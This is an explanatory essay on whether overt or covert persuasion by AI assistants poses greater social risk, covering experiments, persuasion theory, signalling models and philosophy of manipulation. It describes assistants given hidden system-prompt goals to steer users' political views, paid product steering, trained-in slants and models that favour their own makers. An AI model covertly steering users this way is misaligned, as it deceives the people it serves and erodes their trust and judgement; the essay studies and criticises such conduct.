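# Overt and covert persuasion by AI assistants, and which poses the greater risk to society

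## What overt and covert persuasion mean for an AI assistant

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary conversation. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They run on large language models, systems that learn from vast amounts of text how to produce a fitting reply. People consult them about recipes, travel plans, medical worries and sometimes politics. Whoever controls an assistant can also use it to influence its users. A company that wants users to support a policy, prefer a brand or think well of a candidate can have the assistant argue for this openly or steer users without their knowledge.

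Whether overt or covert persuasion does more harm to society matters in practice as well as in theory, because legislators have begun to write disclosure rules. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, object that such a notice identifies the machine but does not state its purpose. Judging that objection requires care with the words "persuasion" and "manipulation", which writers on the subject use in several senses.

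### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) uses "persuasion" to mean changing what someone believes or where they stand on a particular matter. That covers both a doctor's advice and a swindler's pitch, so *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), by a group largely from Google DeepMind, divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide well. Deception is manipulation that plants false beliefs. Coercion is not persuasion, because a person can at least in theory resist persuasion but cannot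 realistically resist a serious threat.

Some writers, such as Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserve "persuasion" for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. The wider sense, which also covers influence that doesn't rely on such reasons, is more useful for comparing open with hidden influence, because real conversations mix the two kinds. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that experts disagree about where legitimate influence ends and harmful manipulation begins.

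Covertness is a separate property, which Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) define in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It depends on the person's awareness of the attempt, regardless of whether the AI's statements are true. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns against tying the two too closely. Philosophers disagree about whether concealment is what makes manipulation wrong.

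Overt persuasion is an attempt to influence whose purpose the person knows. Covert persuasion, or hidden steering, is an attempt whose purpose is neither stated nor evident from the exchange. The distinction does not depend on whether the content is true. A chatbot that announces its campaign may quote false statistics, and an assistant with a hidden aim may say nothing false and persuade by selecting which facts to present. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) set up the second situation in one experimental condition by giving the model a covert goal and instructing it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

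### What a company can hide

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that anyone who calls an influence hidden must specify what is hidden. It could be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or how the message was generated. Klenk notes that under the last reading, every undeclared piece of AI text would count as manipulation. For an AI assistant, it helps to distinguish four facts.

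- **Identity:** the speaker is an AI. Identity disclosure reveals this.
- **Sponsor:** some person or organisation pays for the message or stands behind it. Sponsor disclosure names them. (Historians of propaganda sort messages on this point, into white, grey and black.)
- **Aim:** there is something the user is supposed to end up believing or doing.
- **Instructions:** most companies give their chatbots a system prompt, a set of standing orders that users normally do not see. Intent disclosure covers both the aim and these orders.

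A person can know any one of these without the others. An AI's identity is easy to miss in written text. When Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave people AI-written political messages with no label, 39% thought the author was human, 31% thought it was an AI, and the rest were unsure. An AI is easier to recognize in a live chat. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, 98% of the participants who saw no label still said they had talked to an AI chatbot.

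Users can know they are talking to an AI without knowing its aim, which its reputation as a helper conceals. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a ChatGPT-like assistant and recruited 3,160 people to use it as an ordinary AI tool. For some of them, the system prompt included a passage headed "Private confidential goals", which instructed the model to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The model was to do this in a sentence or two, and only when it fit naturally into the conversation. These users already knew they were talking to an AI, so a banner disclosing that would have added nothing. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes this as a gap between stated intent, such as helping or informing, and hidden intent, such as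 selling more or steering the user to an outcome.

### Stated purpose and evident purpose

People learn a persuader's purpose either by being told or by inferring it from the conversation. Before the chat, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third of their participants a card that warned them the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the position it would defend and reproduced the instructions. Even without a warning, people would have little doubt about the purpose of a chatbot that opens with a tax policy and answers every objection with more evidence for the same side.

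In much of the experimental evidence on "overt" AI persuasion, the persuasion counts as overt only because its purpose is evident. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports large British experiments, with 76,977 participants, in which models were prompted to win people over to a given stance. The most effective of these prompts, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr reused word for word and reprint, expressly forbids the model to tell the user that its goal is to persuade. Judged by its instructions, such a chatbot is covert, but the amount of one-directional argument it produces, in conversations that averaged seven turns and nine minutes, makes it more overt.

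Studies can measure whether people see through the persuasion, and the results vary. Velez and colleagues asked participants how much they felt the assistant was trying to persuade them. A single conversation devoted to basic income scored 1.55 standard deviations (SD) higher on this question than a chat about autumn, while eight weeks of hidden steering scored only 0.13 SD higher than the unmodified assistant. A standard deviation is the usual spread of answers. The amount of text probably contributes to the difference. The median devoted conversation contained 212 words in sentences naming basic income, compared with 54 in a conversation with a hidden remark.

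The undisclosed chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study is less clearly overt. They measured persuasion knowledge, meaning what a person knows or believes about a persuader's motives and tactics, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as the neutral point. The average was about 4.6 without disclosure, and disclosing the chatbot's intent raised it by 0.57. The average without disclosure should have been higher if the chatbot's purpose had been plain to nearly everyone. Presumably some participants recognized that purpose and others did not, so the same conversation was overt for some and covert for others.

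Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people whether a system tried to change them can itself prompt a yes. Including a comparison group that answers the same question about a harmless chat, as Velez and colleagues did, solves most of this problem.

### Four cases

The following cases are invented, and a rent cap stands in for any disputed policy.

| Case | What the user knows | What stays hidden | Type |
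|---|---|---|---|
| A party's chatbot, labelled as such, argues for a rent cap | It is an AI, the party runs it, and it is there to win support | The wording of its instructions | Overt |
| A shopping assistant puts one maker's kettle first because the maker pays for it | It is an AI that helps with shopping | The payment, the aim and the instructions | Covert |
| A general assistant slips remarks against rent caps into talk about budgets and moving house | It is an AI | The aim, the instructions and whoever ordered them | Covert |
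| A general assistant leans against rent caps as a result of its training, though nobody intended it | It is an AI | The lean itself, possibly from the company too | Borderline |

The party's chatbot is overt even if no user reads its system prompt, because users only need to know its aim to discount what it says. It would still be overt without its label if it kept arguing at length, because users would then know its purpose, though not its sponsor.

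People using the shopping assistant may expect shops to push certain brands, but they still don't know that this kettle comes first because of a payment. The definition depends on what the person knows, so a line in the terms of service changes little if nobody reads it. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) gives a similar example, a cooking assistant that mentions a branded appliance without disclosing sponsorship. That user asked for cooking help and may be on guard about products, whereas the person planning a house move did not ask about rent caps and has no particular reason to treat a passing remark about them as advocacy.

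An unintended lean is harder to classify as overt or covert. There is little doubt that such leanings exist. In *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026) had models hold dialogues on 12 questions, from climate change to taste in music, and developed a statistical method to separate out, among other biases, a pull towards each model's own default stance. Training can introduce a slant in several ways. Models imitate human writing, which contains plenty of manipulation, and developers then adjust them using human ratings. Srivastav and colleagues cite findings that this adjustment can leave a model too persuasive when defending wrong claims, or too ready to mirror the user's opinions.

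To the user, this looks exactly like covert persuasion, because the replies push one way and nothing reveals it. But covert persuasion is an *attempt*, with a purpose that somebody could have stated, and here there may be no such purpose. Carroll and colleagues offer a partial solution. They ascribe intent to a system when observers can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective, which they say doesn't imply that the system has a mind. A model that has learned to flatter because flattery received high ratings might meet that test, but one that only reproduces the most common opinion in its training texts would not.

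The case is also borderline in practice, because a company can disclose an aim but can at most report an accidental slant that it has measured. If the company finds the slant, likes the result and leaves it in place, the case becomes close to covert persuasion.

### What makes persuasion a risk to a society

A persuasive conversation is not yet a social problem. The risk depends on how many people meet the message (reach), how far it moves those who meet it (acceptance), how much damage each changed mind does, and how readily anyone can notice the influence and answer it. As a rough product:

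*risk ≈ people reached × share of them who change their minds × harm per changed mind × share of that harm left uncorrected*

Velez and colleagues make the same distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. A hypothetical example shows why it matters. A campaign chatbot that attracts 20,000 people and converts 10 of every 100 changes 2,000 minds. A popular assistant with a hidden instruction may convert only one user in a thousand, but with ten million users it changes 10,000 minds. With half a million users, it changes only 500. Real campaigns also tend to struggle with reach. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people will sit through demanding political discussions with an AI when no researcher is paying them, and Simon thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

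Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation does process harm even if it fails, because it tries to get around a person's reasoning. Outcome harm depends on whether the new belief or action works against that person's interests, so a chatbot that talks a smoker into quitting may do no outcome harm. They add that harms too small to matter to one person may add up to a large harm across a society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that manipulative AI content could also erode trust in information systems generally. Adding up harms to individual users would not capture this well, because the loss of trust would affect people whom no chatbot ever tried to persuade.

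Users and outsiders may both detect covert persuasion. The detection rate is the share of users who notice that an assistant is steering them, or can even say towards what. Velez and colleagues argue that hidden steering has to appear in an assistant's replies, where independent auditors can look for it. Srivastav and colleagues are less hopeful, because steering may appear only with certain phrasings or for certain users. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is slanted and a detector wrongly flags one clean reply in 100. The auditor then gets about a hundred false alarms for each slanted reply. Overt persuasion requires no such search, and its opponents know at once that there is an argument to answer.

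The four factors also conflict with each other. If a company instructs its assistant to raise a topic more often, it gains reach but makes discovery more likely.

### Reading the numbers

Studies report acceptance in units that look similar but differ. Suppose 1,000 people rate the rent cap from 0 to 100, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation (SD) of 25. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them fall between 25 and 75. A conversation then raises every rating by 5 points on the scale, or 0.2 SD (5 divided by 25). A pollster who counts everyone above 50 as a supporter will see support rise from 50% to about 58%, or 8 percentage points. The SD figure can be compared across studies that use different scales, while the pollster's figure depends on how many people were close to 50 before the conversation.

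Hackenburg and colleagues use "percentage points" for movement on the 0–100 scale. Their average effect of 9.4 therefore means that ratings ended up 9.4 points higher, and does not directly measure how many people changed sides. Velez and colleagues use the term for a share of people. In their trial, the overt conversation moved opinion by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 of a point on a five-point scale, and by 21 percentage points when they recast one question as a yes-or-no ballot. Hidden steering moved it by 0.034 SD, or 0.05 of a point, and by 1 percentage point on the ballot, too little to distinguish from zero. The figures for hidden steering average over everyone whose assistant had the secret instruction, including the four in ten who never saw a remark about basic income. They therefore depend on both how many people saw a remark and how much it persuaded them, while the overt figures come from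 people whom the researchers had shown the argument.

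## Theories of how people respond when they know a persuader's purpose

People tend to believe a message less once they know what the speaker wants from them. Psychological theories describe what people do when they notice someone trying to persuade them, while economic models calculate how far a sensible listener should believe someone who may have a reason to mislead. The two approaches differ on when it helps to tell people the speaker's purpose.

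### The Persuasion Knowledge Model

In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, a paper about consumers and sellers, Friestad and Wright (1994) objected that research on persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and how well they cope with them. In their model, the target of persuasion draws on three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge is about the subject, such as how kettles differ or what rent caps have done in other cities. Agent knowledge is about the persuader's character, competence and goals. Persuasion knowledge is about which tactics exist, how they work on attention, emotion or trust, and whether they are fair. Later writers often use "persuasion knowledge" more broadly. For example, Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, include people's assumptions about what marketers hope to accomplish.

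People who know little about a topic rely more on what they know about persuasion. Someone who has never thought about rent caps cannot easily check a claim about them, but can still ask who is making it and why. Covert persuasion takes away this fallback, which people need most when they know little about the topic.

Persuasion knowledge affects people's responses only once they recognize an attempt to persuade. *This is Advertising! Effects of Disclosing Television Brand Placement on Adolescents* makes this point about products placed in television programmes, where the advertising looks like part of the story. Once people recognize the attempt, they see the same words or actions as a tactic and respond to them differently, which Friestad and Wright call a change of meaning. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* gives the example of a restaurant whose page on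 the review site Yelp shows no hygiene grade. One diner takes the gap for an oversight or a glitch, while another, who knows why businesses leave things out, suspects that the restaurant is hiding a bad grade. Similarly, a shopper takes a shopping assistant's remark that a kettle boils quickly as advice until they learn that the kettle's maker paid for the remark.

When people recognise a persuasion attempt, they cope with it in ways that include more than resistance. They may want to reach a sound opinion of the product, assess the seller, or get better at spotting such tactics in future. A customer can recognise the purpose of a sales pitch, judge it fair and still buy. *Beyond Skepticism* reports four studies in which drawing on persuasion knowledge could make a persuader more credible, contrary to the usual assumption that it always leads to scepticism.

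People who resist persuasion can attack the content of the message, its source or the tactics behind it. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) reviews research suggesting that dismissing the source takes less effort than arguing with the content, because the person has only one cue to consider. It also reports that a warning works better when some time passes before the message arrives, since people can use that time to prepare counterarguments. A notice that appears seconds before a chat begins gives them little time to do so.

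The model also implies that tactics become less effective as people learn to recognize them. Most adults have had decades of practice with advertisements and only a few years with AI assistants. They can learn about hidden steering only if somebody exposes it.

### When disclosure should change nothing

A disclosure can activate persuasion knowledge only if it tells people something about the persuader's purpose that they don't already know. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier work on sponsored Facebook posts to support the claim that disclosure adds little when the intent is obvious. A banner stating the purpose of a political party's chatbot would therefore add little. An AI label may also have no effect, because it doesn't state the speaker's goals.

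Limited attention can also keep people from using their persuasion knowledge. Campbell and Kirmani (2000) compared how a salesperson is judged by customers, who are busy with the conversation, and by observers, who have attention to spare. When an ulterior motive came readily to mind, both groups used their persuasion knowledge. When the motive was less accessible, the customers were less likely to use it than the observers were. The user of an AI assistant is busy like the customer, for example reading answers while planning a house move. A vague line about "partners" would take spare attention to interpret. A plain statement of the aim might work even on a busy user, who would not have to infer the motive.

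Some people are more vigilant than others, but vigilance helps only if there is something to notice. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compared people who mainly guard against losses with people who mainly pursue gains. The two groups judged brands differently only when an advertisement gave some sign of manipulative intent without making it obvious. When there was no visible sign, the more cautious group was no more critical than the other. If the same holds for AI assistants, a wary user has little protection against steering that leaves no sign in the replies.

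### Reactance

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed a different source of resistance in 1966. People value being free to choose what to think and do, and pressure on that freedom produces reactance, a motivation to get it back. *When Visual Communication Backfires* describes the theory as a causal sequence. A person believes they have a freedom, and something threatens it, which can be the persuasion attempt itself. The person then experiences reactance and tries to restore the freedom, often by doing or believing the opposite of what the persuader wants.

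The two theories differ over how far a warned person will move. Suppose someone rates a rent cap at 50 out of 100 and would move to 60 after an unlabelled argument in its favour. If they are warned, discounting the argument would leave them between 50 and 60, while reactance could lower their rating to 45, a "boomerang effect". Fransen and colleagues explain that this can happen even when the message serves the person's interests or agrees with what they already think.

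The theories also propose different triggers. People use persuasion knowledge when they recognize a motive or tactic, however politely the persuader speaks. Reactance is a response to pressure, so wording matters a great deal. Fransen and colleagues quote "No other conclusion makes any sense" as the kind of sentence that provokes it. They describe reactance as a mixture of anger and counterarguing, so researchers can distinguish it from discounting a message without anger. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment, a warning about the chatbot's purpose increased counterarguing but not anger, which looks more like discounting. Opinions still moved in the chatbot's direction.

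Openness about a purpose can therefore either draw attention to the pressure or make it easier to accept. In *Don't touch that dial*, an experiment on smart thermostats, people were about a third of a standard deviation less angry about changes to their settings when the changes came with an explanation. Adjusting a thermostat is very different from political campaigning, but the result is evidence that candour doesn't always provoke people. Covert persuasion avoids reactance as long as people don't feel pushed.

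Fransen and colleagues list the fear of deception as a motive separate from reactance. They cite research in which deceptive advertising made people sceptical of unrelated advertisements from other sources. Psychology alone doesn't establish how much scepticism would be justified, but the economic models address that question.

### An honest adviser and a paid promoter

Suppose a product is good with probability 0.5. An honest adviser examines it and says "buy" only if it is good, while a paid promoter always says "buy". The listener cannot tell which one is speaking, and believes with probability *q* that it is the promoter.

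If the product is good, the listener is certain to hear "buy". If it is bad, only a promoter would say so, which happens with probability *q*. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives the chance that a recommended product is good:

*P(good, given "buy") = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5q) = 1 ÷ (1 + q)*

A promoter's "buy" contains no information, so a listener who knew the adviser was a promoter would stay at 0.5. A listener who knew the adviser was honest would go to 1. The table compares these two figures with the listener's actual belief.

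| Suspicion *q* | Belief after "buy" | Excess trust in a promoter | Trust an honest adviser loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

A hidden promoter enjoys nearly all the trust that an honest adviser deserves at *q* = 0.05, but gains nothing at *q* = 1. Eilat and Neeman (2023) state the general principle that a listener who does not believe the speaker cannot be deceived. But a listener who mistook an honest adviser for a promoter would not believe that adviser either.

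These beliefs can leave the listener worse off. Suppose the product is worth £100 if it is good and nothing if it is bad, and sells for £80. The listener should buy only if the chance that it is good is above 0.8, which requires *q* to be below 0.25. At *q* = 0.05 the listener buys, and if the adviser was a promoter, has paid £80 for something worth £50 on average. At *q* = 0.5 the listener does not buy, and if the adviser was honest, misses a gain of £20.

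Listeners with an accurate *q* are wrong about individual advisers but right on average. If 100 promoters and 100 honest advisers each assess one product, the promoters say "buy" 100 times and the honest advisers about 50 times. About 100 of those 150 recommended products are good, which matches the listeners' estimate of 0.67. Misjudging how common promoters are is more dangerous. If listeners assume 5% when the true share is half, they put the chance that a recommended product is good at 0.95 instead of 0.67.

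Averaging is also less reassuring with an AI assistant than with many separate advisers. If an assistant that serves millions of people has a hidden aim, everyone it steers trusts it too much at the same time and is misled in the same direction.

Complete disclosure would solve the problem in this example. Listeners' belief would stay at 0.5 after a declared promoter said "buy" and rise to 1 after anyone else did, so honest advisers would gain as well. Incomplete disclosure, however, would make the promoters who break the rule more persuasive than they were before it existed. Suppose 50 of 100 advisers are promoters and 40 of them declare it. Among the 60 without a label, 10 are promoters, so *q* falls to one in six and belief after an unlabelled "buy" rises from 0.67 to 0.86. If listeners wrongly assume that everyone complies, they believe those ten completely.

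### Advisers whose bias is unknown

The example is a special case of a model in *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), where an honest adviser's private judgement is right with probability γ. The listener's belief after hearing "buy" is then (*q* + (1 − *q*)γ) ÷ (1 + *q*), which reduces to the formula above when γ is 1. If honest advisers are right 80% of the time and *q* is 0.05, the listener's belief is 0.77 instead of 0.95, so a hidden promoter gains less by imitating fallible advisers.

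Morris's main result concerns advisers who want people to listen to them again. Suppose γ is 0.8, the listener initially thinks the adviser is equally likely to be honest or a promoter, and promoters always say "buy". If an honest adviser recommends a product that turns out to be good, the listener's confidence in the adviser's honesty still falls from 0.5 to 0.44, because a promoter recommends every good product while an honest adviser misses one in five. If the product turns out to be bad, confidence falls to 0.17. Saying "don't buy" raises it to 1, since no promoter would say that.

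Honest advisers who fear looking biased have a reason to say "don't buy" about products they believe in. In Morris's example, a social scientist has concluded that affirmative action is bad policy against racism, but fears that if she says so she will look racist and the policy maker will stop listening to her on later questions. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information, even though she and the policy maker want the same thing. *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) finds a similar asymmetry among financial analysts. Once investors doubt analysts' incentives, honest analysts can under certain conditions credibly pass on bad news about a share, but never good news.

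Reputation also restrains dishonest advisers, though imperfectly. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) shows why an adviser benefits from building credibility through reliable service, and when he benefits from exploiting it. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) shows that when even honest information is often wrong, an opportunist can mislead people repeatedly without their ever fully finding out. A general-purpose assistant fits this pattern well. Thousands of sound answers about recipes and train times would keep users' suspicion (*q*) low, and a slanted remark about a disputed policy could pass for an ordinary error.

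### Advisers whose bias is known

A listener can still learn something from an adviser with a known bias, as long as the two want roughly the same thing. The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). For example, a financial adviser might know what share of a client's savings should go into a fund, while to the client every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The adviser earns a commission and wants the client to invest 12 percentage points more than is right, and the client knows this.

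Exact advice cannot work here, because if the client followed precise figures, the adviser would add 12 points to each of them, and the client would stop taking them literally. Broad advice can still work. Suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high", and the client responds by investing 13% or 63%. When the right share is 20%, the adviser wants the client to invest 32%, which is closer to 13% than to 63%, so the adviser truthfully says "low". The adviser switches to "high" at a right share of 26%, where the adviser wants 38% and both responses miss by 25 points.

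*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses this model as a benchmark for language models, on the grounds that they usually give advice after seeing the facts and cannot bind themselves to a reporting policy that outsiders have verified. In its calculations, advice quickly loses detail as the adviser's bias grows. A bias of 1 point leaves at most seven usable categories, 4 points four, 8 points three and 12 points two. At 25 points or more, no useful communication is possible. In this model, a known bias makes advice less precise but does not systematically mislead the listener.

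Some economists have found that revealing a bias can do harm. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compare advice from experts who must disclose their bias with advice from experts whose bias the listener can only guess. In many of their cases both sides do better without disclosure, because a strongly biased expert can communicate more precisely when the listener thinks the bias might be mild. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) considers experts who sometimes have nothing to report. If the listener knows that an expert leans towards good news, the expert's silence looks like hidden bad news, and the listener overreacts when the expert just didn't know. When the bias is small, this can leave the listener worse off than if it had stayed secret.

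These results make a case against compulsory disclosure for advisers with modest conflicts of interest, but they apply poorly to hidden political steering. They depend on the expert's advice still being partly based on the facts. That isn't true of a promoter, or of an assistant instructed to argue against whatever the user already thinks, as in the trial by Velez and colleagues, so hiding the aim in those cases doesn't help useful information reach the user.

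People can also use a persuader's known bias to decide whom to believe. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (2013) shows that voters benefit from believing a biased commentator who they know shares their preferences, while commentators with unknown preferences are less informative. A party's labelled chatbot may therefore be a good guide for the party's own supporters.

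### Evidence that the listener can check

The adviser example holds the adviser's behaviour fixed, but disclosure may change it, which matters for chatbots. Cain argues in a dissertation that advisers who must reveal a conflict of interest may exaggerate because they expect the audience to discount their advice, or because they feel entitled to after giving a warning. If the audience discounts the advice too little, the warning leaves it worse off.

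The example also reduces advice to a single word that takes no effort to say and nobody can check. *Signaling Games* (2007) contrasts messages of that kind with a doctor's diplomas, which the patient can reasonably assume are genuine because forgery carries heavy penalties. Morris likewise limits the theory to "soft" information, such as an expert's overall impression. A promoter who provides a laboratory report that the listener can verify may raise the listener's belief from 0.5 to nearly 1, even if the listener is certain of the promoter's motive.

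The formula therefore cannot by itself show that overt persuasion is weak. The example predicts no movement at *q* = 1, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants still moved 6.3 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale after reading its purpose and instructions. Some participants may have found the evidence good, and others may not have discounted it enough. An open persuader can also present a long case, whereas one who hides the aim has to limit how much they argue.

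Knowing a persuader's purpose matters even when everything the persuader says is true. Suppose there are 20 sound studies of rent caps, 8 favourable and 12 unfavourable, and an assistant mentions five of the favourable ones. A user who knows that the assistant is campaigning will wonder about the studies it left out, but a user who takes the five for a fair sample will see strong support for the policy, since five studies picked at random from the 20 would all be favourable only about once in 277 tries.

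## Arguments that hiding the purpose makes influence worse, and the replies

The assistant said nothing false to the user who mistook five favourable studies for a fair sample. Many people would still say that whoever set up the assistant wronged that user, and that a chatbot that campaigned openly would not have. The case against covert persuasion starts from this judgement and adds three claims about society: opponents cannot answer influence they do not know about, one company can push millions of people towards the same view, and when covert persuasion is exposed, people trust honest assistants less than they should.

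### Hidden influence and a person's own judgement

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. People know when they are being persuaded or coerced, but a manipulator's target is unaware of the interference and so cannot take it into account.

Susser and colleagues illustrate this with a martini lover who ought not to drink. In one version, friends who want company put fine martinis in front of her and she gives in. In another, friends who know she worries about her weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, without telling her why, and she stays sober. They count only the second case as manipulation, even though it left her better off by her own standards. When the friends tempted her openly, she could consider what they were doing and resist it.

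On this view, secretly steering someone towards a choice they would have made anyway still wrongs them. Susser and colleagues illustrate what is lost with an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would choose better. But a person is manipulated only if the influence affects how they decide. If a user ignores a hidden remark about rent caps, the company has engaged in what Susser and colleagues call a manipulative practice, but it has not manipulated that user.

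The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that nobody can say exactly what an influencer would have to reveal. Must a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets also explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser and colleagues reply that people rely on assumptions that are usually correct. A smoker can guess roughly why the warning is there. But if the public learned that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to introduce it so that smokers would take up drinking instead, they would rightly feel manipulated. By this standard, an AI company need not explain everything its assistant does, but it would have to disclose an aim that users would not guess, such as a standing instruction to argue against rent caps.

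Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, denies that manipulation has to be hidden. He uses a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she cancels the trip. The father's tactic is obvious but still looks manipulative. Susser and colleagues would say that he coerced her if she could not resist, and persuaded her with bad reasons if she could.

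Klenk also objects that if manipulation requires successful concealment, a customer who sees through a salesman's trick stops it from being manipulation. The salesman does the same thing either way, so it seems odd that whether he manipulates should depend on how alert the customer is. The requirement also suggests that customers who could have seen through the trick are partly to blame. Klenk fears that policymakers would then find it easier to educate the public than to restrain manipulators. The same worry applies to warning labels on chatbots, which leave users to defend themselves.

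Klenk himself proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to think or do something, and picks a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons they have for doing so. On this account, a company would be manipulating people if it secretly ordered its assistant to oppose rent caps with whatever remarks work, and so would a party that openly ran a chatbot trained only to change minds.

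Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, looks instead at the state of mind that the manipulator tries to produce. In his view, manipulation aims to make beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them, for example by planting a false belief or an excessive fear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes how he has since widened this into a "Mistake Account", which also covers pressure that gets people to act against their own better judgement. If this is right, a hidden aim matters because of the mistake it causes. When an assistant is secretly told to make a remark about rent caps, the remark may be true and representative, in which case the user's only mistake is to think that the assistant has no stake in the matter.

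Other philosophers doubt that manipulation is wrong in itself. The encyclopedia entry cites Sarah Buss, who argues that manipulation leaves people making their own choices and is common in courtship, and Sophie Gibert, who thinks manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. Patricia Greenspan ties the wrong to the terms of the relationship between the two parties. Her suggestion fits AI assistants well, because some companies have published those terms. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) quotes OpenAI's rules for its models, under which the assistant must never "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own". A company that publishes such a rule and secretly instructs its assistant otherwise has broken a promise, whichever definition of manipulation is correct.

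The moral argument is therefore strongest when limited to the claim that hidden steering wrongs people who use an assistant on the understanding that it serves them. Some cases may still be worse than others. *The Hidden Puppet Master* treats hiddenness as a sign of manipulation and judges the morality of the influence separately, by whether it benefits the user, how vulnerable the user is and whether the user can reverse the resulting action.

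### Influence that opponents cannot answer

Political advertising on social media raised the problem of rebutting hidden messages before chatbots did. Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Online Political Microtargeting*, describe "dark posts", which only the targeted people can see. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign reportedly used targeted advertisements to remind African-American voters of an old remark by Hillary Clinton, hoping they would not vote. *Facebook Political Ads And Accountability* (2020) points out that if the targeted group is uniform enough, nobody in it is likely to alert others.

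Hidden steering by an AI assistant is even harder to expose than a dark post, which is an advertisement shown only to the people it targets. People who see a political dark post at least know that it is a political advertisement, and can send a copy to a journalist. Someone who reads an assistant's passing remark about rent caps while planning a house move sees nothing to report, so a tenants' union that might have replied to the campaign doesn't hear of it.

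Opponents can still reply to an argument when its purpose is hidden. Supporters of rent caps publish their case whether or not an assistant is covertly arguing against them, and Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues expect people who see manipulative advertising to keep learning about politics from other sources. But users who don't know the assistant is trying to persuade them have no reason to check its remarks against that debate.

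Outsiders can also test an assistant's replies for steering. Finke and Casper took 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and had 21 of those companies' models discuss them, using 25 prompts. They checked whether each model criticized its own maker less than the other companies, since a model that is mild about every company isn't favoring its maker. The test found this bias in models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, but found no evidence of it in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

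This is good evidence that outsiders can detect a lean, but it also shows how much work detection takes. Finke and Casper note that ordinary use would not reveal the pattern. They also had a good idea of where to look, because any company has an interest in its own reputation. An auditor searching for a secret sponsor would not know which topic to test. The results also cannot show whether anyone ordered the lean. Covert persuasion can therefore be answered, contrary to what its opponents say, but the answer may come months late and reach few of the people the assistant influenced. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) explores a quicker remedy, an interface that points out manipulation to users during the conversation.

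### One instruction and millions of conversations

Human advisers have biases too, but these vary from one adviser to another. Finke and Casper point out that hundreds of millions of instances of an AI model share identical biases. Suppose 10,000 human advisers serve equal numbers of clients, and each pushes those clients 10 points for or against a rent cap on a 100-point scale, independently and in a random direction. Most of the pushes cancel out, so the average opinion among all the clients typically moves by only about 10 ÷ √10,000, or 0.1 of a point. An assistant that pushes the same people 1 point in one direction moves the average by 1 point, which is ten times as far, even though it pushes each person only a tenth as hard.

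The argument works only if the assistant pushes users in the same direction. Velez and colleagues told their assistant to oppose each user's existing view. Across a whole country, that instruction would draw supporters and opponents closer together and might hardly change the average opinion. A company with a stake in the policy would push everyone toward the side it favored.

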